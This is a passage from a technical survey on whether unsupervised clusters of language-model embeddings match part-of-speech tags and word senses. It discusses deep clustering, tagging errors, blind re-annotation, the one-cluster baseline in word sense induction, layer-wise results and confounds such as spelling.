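Gupta and colleagues raised purity to 77.6 percent with deep clustering, which changes the vectors while it clusters them. A neural network first compresses each vector into fewer dimensions, keeping enough information to reconstruct the original. The program then gives each instance a share in every cluster. If zᵢ is the compressed vector of instance i and μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, the share is

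qᵢⱼ = (1 + |zᵢ − μⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + |zᵢ − μₖ|²)⁻¹

An instance at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another has weights of 1/2 and 1/5, so its shares are 0.71 and 0.29. The program squares each share, divides it by the size of its cluster and rescales the results to add up to 1. With clusters of equal size, this gives 0.86 and 0.14. Training then adjusts the network and the centres to bring the actual shares closer to these sharper ones, and the process repeats.

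These calculations use no tags. But deep clustering pulls instances toward the cluster centres, so it partly creates the tight groups seen in a plot of the result. The plain k-means score is better evidence about the distances in BERT itself. Adding spelling features raised the deep-clustering score to 79.5, still slightly below the score of the 2012 program that gives every word a single tag.

Probes detected grammatical information spread fairly evenly over the layers of English BERT, whereas clusters matched the part-of-speech tags best in the middle layers. El-Assady and colleagues found that lower layers emphasise part of speech over word sense, which could be true even if middle layers separate the parts of speech more clearly.

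### Naming clusters after looking at them

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means to divide the 50,265 stored token vectors of RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, into 200 clusters. The model looks up these vectors before any context affects them. The clusters ranged in size from one token to 1,524.

The authors then read through the clusters to find what their members had in common. They set 74 aside as uninteresting, including 59 that contained only special symbols and pieces of words. Some of the others had only capitalised words, only adjectives or only verbs, and some contained words ending in "-ing" or "-ed". The authors listed 67 clusters as clear examples of shared meaning, such as body parts, clothing and time zones.

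Many of these names are convincing, but a reader cannot tell by inspecting a cluster which property formed it. Two clusters appear as examples of both adverbs and words ending in "-ly". The five most central words in a cluster named "Commerce" are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which another reader might have called abstract nouns ending in "-ion". The central words of "Claims" include "problems", "incidents" and "restrictions", all plural nouns.

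People who name a cluster after seeing its words can usually find a name that fits. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) at least let annotators call a cluster uninterpretable. Grindrod and Grindrod added a stricter check by testing whether their clusters were sensitive to five properties that people had already rated for many words, such as pleasantness and the age at which people learn them. Those ratings could have contradicted the clusters, but part of speech was not one of the five properties.

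Scoring clusters against part-of-speech tags fixes the labels in advance, but the score can still overstate the match. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87 percent of the last-layer clusters in BERT, 83 percent in RoBERTa and 86 percent in a multilingual model map to one part of speech. The models had apparently been trained on tagging first, so the tags may have shaped the vectors. A cluster containing only "the" would also count as a match. Some of the mixed clusters made sense, such as one that grouped the adjective "Swedish" with the proper noun "Sweden".

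### Newer models and speech

For larger models, the evidence on parts of speech is thinner. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) trained a program without labels to find 2,000 recurring patterns, or "chunks", in each layer of LLaMA-3, then measured each chunk's correlation with Penn Treebank tags on 5,000 words. Some chunks corresponded closely to a tag, most clearly for possessives. The possessive match may partly reflect spelling, since the Penn scheme gives the ending "'s" its own tag. Searching 2,000 chunks for the best match to each tag also makes chance matches more likely, especially for rare tags. The tags came from an automatic tagger, so they include its errors.

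Other studies have clustered representations from newer models but compared the clusters with annotations other than part of speech. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that k-means clusters from models including Llama, Gemma and Qwen matched human categories of concepts better than chance. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) clustered seven models' representations of 36,308 short texts, which were labeled using a set of 28 emotions. The strongest division was into two groups, roughly pleasant and unpleasant. If part of speech behaves similarly, clusters could separate nouns from verbs well and still miss most of the distinctions among 45 tags.

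Models that learn from sound have a harder task because they receive no written words. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch to find out when such models pick up linguistic structure. Their part-of-speech test used 50 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with three recordings of each word. The program spaCy assigned the tags from the written text, and the paper calls them the "true" labels. spaCy's documentation gives an accuracy of 95 percent. At that rate, about 30 of the 600 tags would be wrong.

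De Heer Kloots and colleagues call this analysis clustering, but they fitted the projection to the part-of-speech tags with linear discriminant analysis. They then computed the silhouette in that projection, using recordings of words left out when fitting it. Recognising the same words therefore cannot explain the result, but like a probe's accuracy, it shows only that a trained projection can recover part of speech.

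As a baseline, they also tested a model trained on sounds other than speech. In one speech model that they tracked closely, part-of-speech scores passed this baseline only after about 25,000 training steps, while scores for most other linguistic properties passed it at around 10,000. The finished model's raw score would not have shown how well the sound of the words alone separates parts of speech.

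### Tagging errors, borderline cases and failures of the model

Suppose a cluster of nouns contains an instance of "run" tagged as a verb. The annotator may have made a mistake, the use may lie between the two categories, or the model may have represented the word badly. The clusters may also reflect a property other than part of speech, such as topic.

Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016), in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, studied such mismatches in the British National Corpus, which has about 98 million automatically tagged words. They attached a tag to each lemma before training the embeddings, so the noun "love" and the verb "love" had separate vectors.

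Sixteen clusters of the vectors for the 10,000 most frequent words had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.52 against the part-of-speech tags, which the authors attribute to words clustering by meaning. A classifier trained on the tags could predict nearly all of them from the same vectors (F-score 0.98), so most of the mismatches in the clusters were not tagging errors.

The gap between the two methods is partly due to how k-means forms groups. In a separate experiment with embeddings trained on untagged text, a classifier that used each word's nearest neighbours tagged 81 percent of test words correctly, compared with 84 percent for one that could learn which coordinates to use. So most of a word's nearest neighbours can share its part of speech even when the largest groups are based on meaning.

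Kutuzov and colleagues used the classifier, not the clusters, to look for suspicious tags. They applied it to 17,000 less frequent words, and its predictions differed from the corpus tags for about 10 percent of them. After foreign words and typing errors were excluded, 1,558 words remained. The table shows some of the main groups, with the likely causes that the researchers suggest.

| Categories in conflict | Words | Likely cause |
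|---|---|---|
| Proper noun and common noun | 438 | Too few contexts for rare names such as "stonehenge" |
| Adjective and noun | 503 | Borderline uses, such as "starboard" before another noun |
| Verb tagged, adjective predicted | 57 | Borderline participles, as in "was overgrown" |
| Noun tagged, numeral predicted | 55 | Questionable guidelines: "£70" is a noun but "1776" is a numeral |
| Adverb tagged, adjective predicted | 20 | Tagging errors, such as "plain" in "makes it plain that" |

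The clearest tagging errors make up only about 1 percent of these words. They matter more in running text, because "plain", "clear" and "sharp" alone are tagged as adverbs about 600 times, mostly in this type of clause. The method could find these errors because "plain" had a separate vector for its uses tagged as an adverb, and the words around those uses were typical of adjectives.

The tags helped create both the vectors and the classifier, so this check is not label-free. If the automatic tagger had mislabelled nearly every word of some type in the same way, the classifier would have learned that mistake, and no outlier would have revealed it.

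El-Assady and colleagues found label errors in matrices that were reordered without using the labels. In such a matrix, a wrong tag would show up as a single verb label inside a block of nouns. A borderline use or a badly represented instance would look the same, so reviewers can use the matrix to choose which tags to check, but not to decide which ones to change.

### How often do human annotators agree?

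Even a perfect model would not match human tags completely. If two annotators independently reach the 97 percent accuracy that Jurafsky and Martin report, they will give the same tag about 94 percent of the time.

Annotators probably agree less often on the ambiguous words that make the best test. Suppose a third of all instances are ambiguous between two tags and all the mistakes fall among them. Annotators would then be 91 percent accurate on these instances, and two annotators would agree on about 84 percent of them. Clusters that matched 85 percent of the tags in such a sample could be about as close to one annotator as a second annotator is.

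### Blind re-annotation

Correcting only the tags that disagree with the clusters raises agreement even if the clusters are meaningless. Suppose that 1,000 instances are half nouns and half verbs, that 3 percent of the tags are wrong, and that a program assigns each instance to one of two clusters at random. About 500 tags will disagree with the clusters, and about 15 of those will be wrong. Correcting those 15 raises agreement from 50 to 51.5 percent.

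Blind re-annotation removes this bias. The researcher first freezes the clusters and records their score against the original tags. She then mixes disputed instances with a random sample of undisputed ones and gives them to two annotators, who work separately and see neither the clusters nor the old tags. Their answers help to identify the cause of each mismatch:

- If both choose the old tag, the clusters probably misplaced the instance or follow another property.
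- If both choose the same new tag, the old one was probably wrong.
- If they choose different tags, the instance may be a borderline case.

Suppose the clusters match 900 of 1,000 tags. The annotators review all 100 disputed instances and 100 of the undisputed ones, and replace 20 tags in the disputed group and 3 in the other. With only two possible tags, each replacement turns a mismatch into a match or the reverse. Correcting just the disputed tags would raise agreement to 92 percent. But an error rate of 3 percent among the 900 undisputed tags implies about 27 more mistakes, so the better estimate is

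(900 + 20 − 27) / 1,000 = 89.3 percent

The clusters were useful for finding errors, since a disputed tag was nearly seven times as likely to be wrong as an undisputed one. That ratio is rough, because three errors in a sample of 100 undisputed tags are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Reviewing more undisputed tags would narrow that range. Correcting the tags fairly did not improve their match with the clusters.

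Blind annotators can still repeat a problem in the guidelines. If "£70" is a noun and "1776" a numeral under the guidelines, two careful annotators will confirm both tags, even if the model gives the two expressions similar embeddings. The researcher should then keep the tags and report that the embeddings and the tagset group these expressions differently.

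## Do label-free clusters match word senses?

Clusters of contextual embeddings often separate unrelated meanings of a word, such as the financial and river meanings of "bank". They do much worse at reproducing the sense labels of ordinary text, where even the best fully label-free systems score slightly below a baseline that puts every use of a lemma in one cluster.

### Clustering one word at a time

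In word sense induction, a program clusters the instances of each lemma separately. The researcher compares each lemma's clusters with its sense labels and averages the scores. Because no cluster contains different lemmas, a program cannot score well just by telling words apart, as it can when clusters are compared with part-of-speech labels. If the researcher also treats the noun "run" and the verb "run" as separate lemmas, telling nouns from verbs does not raise the score either. A program may still put "ran" and "running" in different clusters because of their inflection, even when their sense is the same.

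Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, credits Schütze (1998) with showing how to find senses by clustering contexts in a vector space. He also describes two 2019 studies of BERT. Reif and colleagues plotted instances of ambiguous words and saw that they often formed well-separated clusters, one for each sense. Wiedemann and colleagues found distinct regions for different senses in BERT, but not in ELMo, an earlier contextual model. Both studies looked at words with several senses, so neither tested whether a program can tell when a word has only one.

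The standard test collections, including the newest, all have the excess of ambiguous words that Mosolova and colleagues criticise. The 2010 collection has 100 nouns and verbs with an average of 3.79 senses each, and the 2013 collection has 50 lemmas, most with exactly 100 instances. A newer competition, Sketch Engine's *Robust Word Sense Induction* (2025), provides about 25 words per language, with at least 1,500 sentences for each. A program that splits every word into several clusters does no harm on such collections, but in ordinary text it would invent senses for thousands of words that have only one.

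### The one-cluster baseline

The development set that Mosolova and colleagues drew from SemCor preserves the natural frequencies of words. It has 15,308 instances of 1,271 lemmas, with an average of 1.94 senses per lemma. Verbs average 2.39 senses, nouns 1.75 and adjectives 1.69. Some lemmas occur only twice and others several hundred times.

They tested several kinds of system on this set. PolyLM, the best earlier system, is a language model that learns a fixed number of vectors for each word, one per potential sense. Another system uses BERT to predict which words could replace the target, then clusters the lists of substitutes. It might group "run" in a baseball sentence with other instances where BERT suggests "point". The simplest approach clusters BERT's embeddings directly. The table gives weighted average BCubed F-scores out of 100.

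| Method | All | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per lemma | 73.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 | 80.0 |
| PolyLM (large) | 73.0 | 74.3 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative clustering | 71.1 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 75.7 |
| Clusters of BERT's substitutes | 71.0 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 75.5 |
| BERT-large, X-means | 70.2 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 |
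| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| One cluster per instance | 24.1 | 24.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

The baseline has the highest overall score because of its results on nouns and adjectives. On verbs, which have the most senses, PolyLM and the larger Llama model beat the baseline by about three points, and BERT matches it. The baseline's overall lead over PolyLM is only 0.6 points, and the paper reports no significance test for it. BERT's scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers chose its layer using these same labels.

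For the last three systems, the researchers gave a large language model all the sentences for a lemma and asked it to assign a sense identifier to each. After about 300 sentences, the Llama models tended to stop, repeat themselves or produce irrelevant text. All three models occasionally produced a request for a list of senses or a refusal.

These models were from 2024, and their low scores probably reflect the task's format more than their grasp of meaning. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o scored 83.2 out of 100 when it could choose from WordNet's list of senses. The best model in their own tests, GPT-5.5, chose correctly 95.6 percent of the time. Those scores do not show how well newer models would do without the list, when they would also have to decide how many senses each word has.

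### What Wiktionary adds

Mosolova and colleagues improved the BERT clusters by adding sentences before clustering. Adding up to 150 sentences per lemma from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, raised the score from 71.1 to 73.6, matching the baseline. The extra sentences may connect instances that otherwise look unrelated. Sentences written by GPT-4o helped less, raising the score to 72.4.

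Only systems that used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, beat the baseline. For the best one, the researchers first fine-tuned BERT so that Wiktionary's example sentences for the same sense got similar vectors. They then added those sentences to the clustering and required examples of the same sense to be in the same cluster. Finally, they set the number of clusters for each word to the number of senses Wiktionary lists.

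This system scored 76.0 on the separate test set, compared with 74.4 for the baseline, 74.0 for BERT with extra Wikibooks sentences and 72.7 for PolyLM. The WordNet labels remained hidden, but people had already divided each word into senses for Wiktionary. The gain therefore shows that Wiktionary's senses help to predict WordNet's, but gives little evidence about whether the embeddings separate senses on their own.

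### Why is one cluster so hard to beat?

Many lemmas in the sample have only one sense, so a single cluster matches their annotations perfectly. Ambiguous words usually have one dominant sense. According to Philippov and colleagues, 73.7 percent of SemCor's labels are the first sense WordNet lists for the word.

BCubed F rewards a single cluster in such cases. Every instance has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share s of the lemma's instances that have its sense, so its F-score is 2s/(1 + s). If 80 of 100 instances have one sense and 20 have another, the average is

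0.8 × (1.6/1.8) + 0.2 × (0.4/1.2) = 0.78

A program could separate the two senses perfectly but split the common one into two clusters of 40. Its F-score would be only 0.73, because each instance of the common sense would have a recall of 0.5. ARI reverses the ranking of the two results, with 0.41 for the program and 0 for the single cluster.

The real data show a similar reversal. PolyLM scored 33.6 on the development set by normalised mutual information, and the baseline scored 28.1. This measure is too lenient toward splitting to prove that PolyLM is better, but it shows that the baseline's win depends on the choice of score.

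Agglomerative clustering was also at a disadvantage. Mosolova and colleagues used it with the silhouette, which is undefined for a single cluster, so the program had to split every lemma with three or more instances. If a lemma has three instances with the same sense, the best possible split is a pair and a single instance, for an F-score of 0.70, whereas the baseline gets 1. X-means, a version of k-means that chooses its own number of clusters, could return a single cluster. It did better on nouns, with 74.8 against 72.3, but still scored below the baseline's 75.2, so the forced splits explain only part of the result.

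Errors in SemCor may also help the baseline. Philippov and colleagues had two language models independently relabel the whole corpus, and each model's labels differed from the originals in about 21 percent of cases, or about 30 percent for verbs. A difference is not necessarily an error, but retraining three older sense-labelling systems on GPT-5.5's labels improved their scores on a separate, human-labelled test by 2.4 to 3.4 points. First senses made up 68.1 percent of GPT-5.5's labels, compared with 73.7 percent of the originals. The baseline of one cluster per lemma would therefore probably score a little lower against the new labels, though nobody appears to have rerun the comparison.

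The baseline's success suggests only that current clustering methods cannot reliably determine, across a whole vocabulary, which words to split and into how many clusters. It does not show that the embeddings lack information about senses, or that clustering would fail for a word with two common, distinct meanings.

### Two uses of a word inside GPT-type models

A more direct approach is to follow individual words through a model's layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) does this for GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The researchers collected 190 pairs of sentences with homonyms, words whose meanings are unrelated, and 97 pairs with words that had acquired a newer, related meaning, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. Claude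 Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. Between 156 and 167 homonym pairs and between 86 and 94 related-meaning pairs passed the checks for each model.

At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. They also converted each vector directly into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the last, and compared the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

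D(P, Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the probabilities that the two predictions give to word i. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and has no upper limit.

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer together in later layers. The table gives the mean cosine distance for homonyms in GPT-2 and the median in the other two models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
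|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In GPT-2, the average divergence between the predictions kept rising, from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. The other two models showed the same trend, as did the words with related meanings.

Scott and colleagues then tested whether the late vectors still determined the output. They took the word's vector from one sentence, inserted it at the same position and layer in the other sentence, and let the model finish its calculation. This required sentences with matching positions, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 of the other pairs. For homonyms, swaps in early layers reproduced 23 to 34 percent of the ten most likely next words from the sentence that supplied the vector. Swaps in middle layers reproduced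 66 to 79 percent, and swaps in late layers 95 to 97 percent. Two late vectors can therefore be fairly close by cosine distance and still lead to almost entirely different predictions, so the model can still distinguish two uses that a clustering algorithm puts together.

The swap is weaker evidence about meaning specifically. A GPT-type model predicts the next word from the current word's final vector, so swapping that vector after the last layer always transfers the whole prediction, even between two contexts in which the word has the same sense. The results for middle layers are more informative, because later layers could have overridden the inserted vector.

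Some of the sentence pairs also cannot test whether distances between vectors reflect word senses, because in these models only earlier words affect a word's vector. The pairs retained for all three models include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which are identical up to "pen", so the two vectors for "pen" must be identical at every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so "river" cannot affect the vector for "bank". Other pairs, such as "The dog bark" and "The tree bark", put the word that indicates the sense before the ambiguous word.

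A control experiment with Llama tested whether position or grammatical role might explain the distances. The researchers compared words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Median distances were 0.11 to 0.22, far below the 0.48 to 0.55 for homonyms. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the two sentences in a homonym pair usually differ in vocabulary and topic. A fairer comparison would use unrelated sentences in which the word has the same sense.

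Without that comparison, it is also unclear whether clusters would be worse in late layers. If distances within a sense fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while distances between senses fell from 0.6 to 0.3, all the vectors would be closer together, but the clusters would be as distinct as before.

### Which layers separate senses best?

These results seem to conflict with El-Assady and colleagues' observation that higher layers group instances by sense. Other work on BERT-type models partly supports that observation. When Mosolova and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors with the silhouette method, the clusters matched SemCor's senses best at layer 11 of 12 in the smaller model and layer 20 of 24 in the larger one.

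Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, averaged the labelled vectors for each sense and assigned each new instance to the sense with the nearest average. This method needs no training beyond the averaging, but it uses labels, so it is not a label-free check. BERT and RoBERTa did best at layer 10 or 11 of 12. DeBERTa-v3, another BERT-type model, did best at layers 7 and 8, and its SemCor score dropped from 71 at those layers to 55 at the final layer.

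Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared same-sense pairs with different-sense pairs, which the study of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen did not do. They used ten sentences for each of a homonym's two meanings and converted cosine similarity into angles. Their score is the average similarity between same-meaning instances minus the average similarity between different-meaning instances, after correcting for how similar random words are at that layer. They tested 21 models and found no layer depth that was best for all of them.

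The table shows where each method found the clearest separation in English.

| Model | Words and measure | Clearest layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SemCor words, clusters against senses | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-base | SemCor words, nearest sense average | 10 of 12 |
| BERT-base | Homonyms, same-sense minus different-sense similarity | 7 of 12 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | SemCor words, nearest sense average | 7 and 8 of 12 |
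| DeBERTa-v3-base | Homonyms, same-sense minus different-sense similarity | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Small | Homonyms, same-sense minus different-sense similarity | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Small | Homonyms, distance between two uses | 4 to 8, counting from 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Homonyms, same-sense minus different-sense similarity | 6 of 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Homonyms, distance between two uses | 7 to 16, counting from 0 |

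Architecture and training account for some of the variation. BERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in hidden words, so their last layers still have to represent the word at the current position. GPT-type models are trained to predict the following word, which may leave information about the current word in a form that cosine distance barely captures. DeBERTa-v3 is trained to detect replaced words, as is ELECTRA, which Teglia and colleagues found also did best before its final layers. However, the two largest GPT-2 models in Ma and colleagues' study peaked at their last layer, so training to predict the next word does not always make senses less distinct there.

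Results also depend on which words are tested. Ma and colleagues found that homonyms whose meanings belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action, were easier to separate than homonyms whose meanings are both nouns or both verbs. In English, this advantage nearly always peaked at an earlier layer than the overall separation of meanings. Scott and colleagues used many homonyms of the first kind, including "box", "fall" and "book", so some of the separation they found in early and middle layers may reflect grammar. SemCor mostly requires finer distinctions within one part of speech, which may take more layers to emerge.

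The remaining differences come from the measures themselves, since even BERT-base has three different best layers in the table. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses another cosine-based score, on which GPT-2's senses are most distinct in the last of its 12 layers, contrary to the pattern of raw distances. BERT's senses are most distinct at the same depth, and ELECTRA's in the middle layers.

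Probes can show the opposite pattern. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on SemCor labels in two versions of Gemma-12B did worst at middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. But these probes chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses across all words. Knowing the word rules out most of those senses, so early layers could do well by encoding which word it is.

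It is risky for a label-free check to reuse the best layer from a study of another model, or even of the same model on different words.

### How finely should senses be divided?

The labels can also cause a poor match. WordNet has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on Sunday. In a sample of 100 ambiguous words, Philippov and colleagues counted an average of 4.44 senses per word in WordNet and 3.24 in five professional dictionaries.

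They also measured how well experts agree on WordNet's senses. Three lexicographers independently labelled 363 instances, choosing from the full list of senses or saying that none fit. All three gave the same answer in 35.5 percent of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.537. The researchers then replaced each WordNet sense with a broader category from a learners' dictionary, without collecting new labels. Full agreement rose to 63.1 percent and kappa to 0.740.

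Merging categories can never lower percentage agreement, so the rise in kappa is better evidence that many disagreements were over fine distinctions. The broader categories came from the researchers' own company, but three public sets of categories also raised agreement.

These figures don't apply to ordinary text, because the researchers selected instances where language models' outputs conflicted with the existing label. Agreement on easy instances would be much higher. In an earlier study, an expert scored 91.25 out of 100 against the uncorrected official labels on a random sample of 400 instances from the same benchmark. The researchers' interface highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or programs had marked as plausible, which may have raised agreement somewhat.

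Teglia and colleagues doubt that fine sense distinctions are the main problem. Their method scored about 90 on example sentences from the *Oxford Dictionary of English* and about 70 on SemCor, although words averaged a similar number of senses in both (2.93 and 2.82). They attribute the gap to the sentences. In layer 8 of DeBERTa-v3, the average similarity in the Oxford data was 66 out of 100 between instances with the same sense and 17 between instances with different senses. In SemCor, the two averages were much closer, at 58 and 46.

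But the number of senses is a poor measure of how close they are in meaning. A word with three related senses counts the same as one with three unrelated senses. Something other than the clarity of the sentences probably also contributes to the gap in the Oxford figures, because it is already 83 to 26 at layer 1, where context has had little chance to influence the vectors.

### One clustering, two verdicts

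How well the same clusters match word senses depends on the granularity of the sense inventory. For example, 100 instances of the verb "run" might fall into two clusters, one with 60 instances about moving on foot and the other with 40 about keeping something going. A coarse inventory has exactly these two senses. A fine inventory divides the first into moving fast, competing in a race and fleeing, and the second into managing a business and operating a machine, which gives five senses with 20 instances each.

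| | Coarse senses | Fine senses |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| BCubed F | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Homogeneity | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Completeness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BCubed F for one cluster of 100 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The clusters match the coarse inventory perfectly but the fine one only moderately well. Completeness stays at 1 because each fine sense falls within a single cluster, so the clusters merged senses but never split any. If the program had scattered the instances at random, completeness would be low as well. The last row shows that coarse senses also raise the baseline score, so a higher score is not necessarily a better result.

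Reporting only the best match from several sense inventories can overstate the agreement, just as reporting only the best of several layers can. The researcher should therefore name the main inventory before comparing any of them with the clusters.

Inventories can also divide the same uses differently. In *A new semantically annotated corpus with syntactic-semantic and cross-lingual senses*, Rakho, Laporte and Constant (2026) labelled instances of 20 French verbs in several ways. (The paper is probably much older than its date, since its latest references are from 2011.) One set of labels comes from a dictionary that distinguishes senses by grammar and meaning, and averages 11 labels per verb. Another consists of the verb's English translations in a parallel corpus and averages 129. A third combines the two and averages 222.

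The translations sometimes combine dictionary senses and sometimes split them. The verb *comprendre* is translated as "understand" both in a sentence about understanding someone's concerns and in one about understanding that fraud will lead to prosecution, but the dictionary puts these uses under different entries. A single entry can also have many translations, including "appreciate", "realise" and "accept". Clusters that matched the dictionary perfectly would therefore both split and merge the translation labels, and neither mismatch would show an error in the embeddings.

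### Comparing distances with graded judgements

Annotators can avoid hard boundaries by rating how well each sense fits, or how similar two uses of a word are. The 2013 test collection shows how much the instructions matter. For its trial data, three annotators rated every WordNet sense of a word on a five-point scale, and an average of 4.97 senses applied to each instance. For the test data, the organisers rated the senses on a four-point scale, and the average was 1.12. The sentences also differed, but a gap this large suggests that a single label per instance often leaves out other senses that a reader would accept.

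Similarity ratings suit a label-free check because they can be compared with embeddings without clustering. The researcher computes the distance between the two instances in each pair and tests whether pairs that people rate as more similar have smaller distances. This uses the whole range of distances, so "run a mile" and "run a race" can be close without having to share a label.

The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Ma and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Haber and Poesio, in which cosine similarity distinguished the uses of ambiguous words much less sharply than human ratings did. Scott and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues that asked GPT-type models to rate the similarity of uses directly. The models' ratings agreed moderately with human judgements but correlated only weakly with the distances between the models' own embeddings. Those distances captured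 the distinctions between uses less well than the ratings did.

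## What besides grammar or meaning could explain the match?

A confound is a property that shapes the vectors and is also correlated with the annotation. Clusters that reflect it can match the labels even when the labels were withheld. Grindrod and Grindrod may have encountered one. Their clusters of RoBERTa's stored vectors were sensitive to people's ratings of iconicity, the degree to which a word sounds like what it means, as "buzz" does. But when they read the clusters, none was clearly about iconicity. They suspect that short words tend to get higher iconicity ratings. If so, some of the clusters may have grouped words by number of syllables.

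For parts of speech and word senses, the obvious alternative explanations are spelling, position in the sentence, topic and the source of the text. A researcher can test each one by labelling the same instances according to it and scoring the frozen clusters against those labels.

### An audit of BERT's clusters

Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) did this for English and German in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*. They took sentences from an older and a newer corpus, which the organisers of a 2020 competition had assembled to study changes in word meaning. Annotators had judged how closely pairs of uses were related, and a program had joined related uses into groups that served as senses. One English target word was "plane", which appeared in sentences about aircraft and about perspective drawing.

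The researchers took each target word's vectors from 12-layer BERT and clustered them by agglomerative clustering. The silhouette chose between two and ten clusters, so the senses had no part in it. They then computed the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the clusters and the senses, and between the clusters and four rival labellings:

- spelling: the exact form of the target word, such as "plane" or "planes"
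- source: the older or the newer corpus
- position: among the first three words of the sentence, among the last three, or in between
- proper names: none in the sentence, one, or more than one.

The table gives the English results. In the third column of scores, BERT received the target word's lemma in place of its original form.

| Labelling | Clusters, layer 1 | Clusters, layer 12 | Clusters, layer 12, with lemma | Human senses |
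|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.158 | |
| Spelling | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.077 | 0.017 |
| Source | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| Position | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.015 | −0.002 |
| Proper names | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

At layer 1, the clusters sort almost entirely by spelling. "Plane" and "planes" are separate vocabulary entries with separate stored vectors, and one layer of processing has changed those vectors little. At layer 12, the clusters still match spelling more than three times as well as they match the senses. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because two clusters can exactly match two spellings but not five senses.

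Laicher and colleagues judge each rival score against two baselines: the rival labelling's score against random clusters, which was close to 0 throughout, and its score against the human senses, in the last column of the table. The second baseline matters because a rival property can have a real connection with sense. In German, the human senses matched the source corpus at 0.083, as one would expect if some words had changed their meaning between the two periods. Clusters that reproduced the senses perfectly would also score 0.083, even without a confound. The German clusters scored only slightly more, 0.110 at layer 12. However, this baseline is lenient because the clusters matched the senses at just 0.119, so sense probably explains only a small part of their match with the corpus.

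Replacing the target word with its lemma cut the English spelling score at layer 12 from 0.389 to 0.077. Some influence of spelling remained, probably because the rest of the sentence still reveals the original form, as "two" does in "two plane". The sense score rose from 0.116 to 0.158. In German, the spelling score fell from 0.439 to 0.150 and the sense score rose from 0.119 to 0.161.

Laicher and colleagues conclude that BERT's poor performance is largely due to spelling. The cluster scores support a weaker claim, because the clusters still matched the senses poorly after most of the influence of spelling was removed. When the researchers averaged layers 9 to 12, using the lemma raised the English sense score only from 0.150 to 0.163 and made no real difference in German. Some of the remaining mismatch comes from the clustering method, which had to split every word's uses into at least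 two clusters and so scored 0 on any word with a single sense. The evidence that spelling hurts performance is stronger in the competition's own task, ranking words by how much their meaning had changed. At layer 12, using the lemma raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.123 to 0.624 for German, though it lowered it slightly for English, from 0.205 to 0.168.

*Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* warns that replacing an inflected word with its lemma may alter the vectors of all the words in the sentence. When Laicher and colleagues converted every word to its lemma, the English sense score at layer 12 was 0.111, no better than with the original text.

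A rival labelling can also be too crude. The clusters for the German word *Ackergerät* (farm equipment) divided mainly by whether the text used an old spelling with "h". The labels put every inflected form in a separate group, so they understated how closely the clusters followed spelling. The old spelling occurs mostly in the older corpus, which makes the effects of spelling and source hard to separate.

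Nobody appears to have repeated the whole audit on a newer model, so its figures apply to BERT. Later studies cover parts of it.

### Clusters within a single spelling

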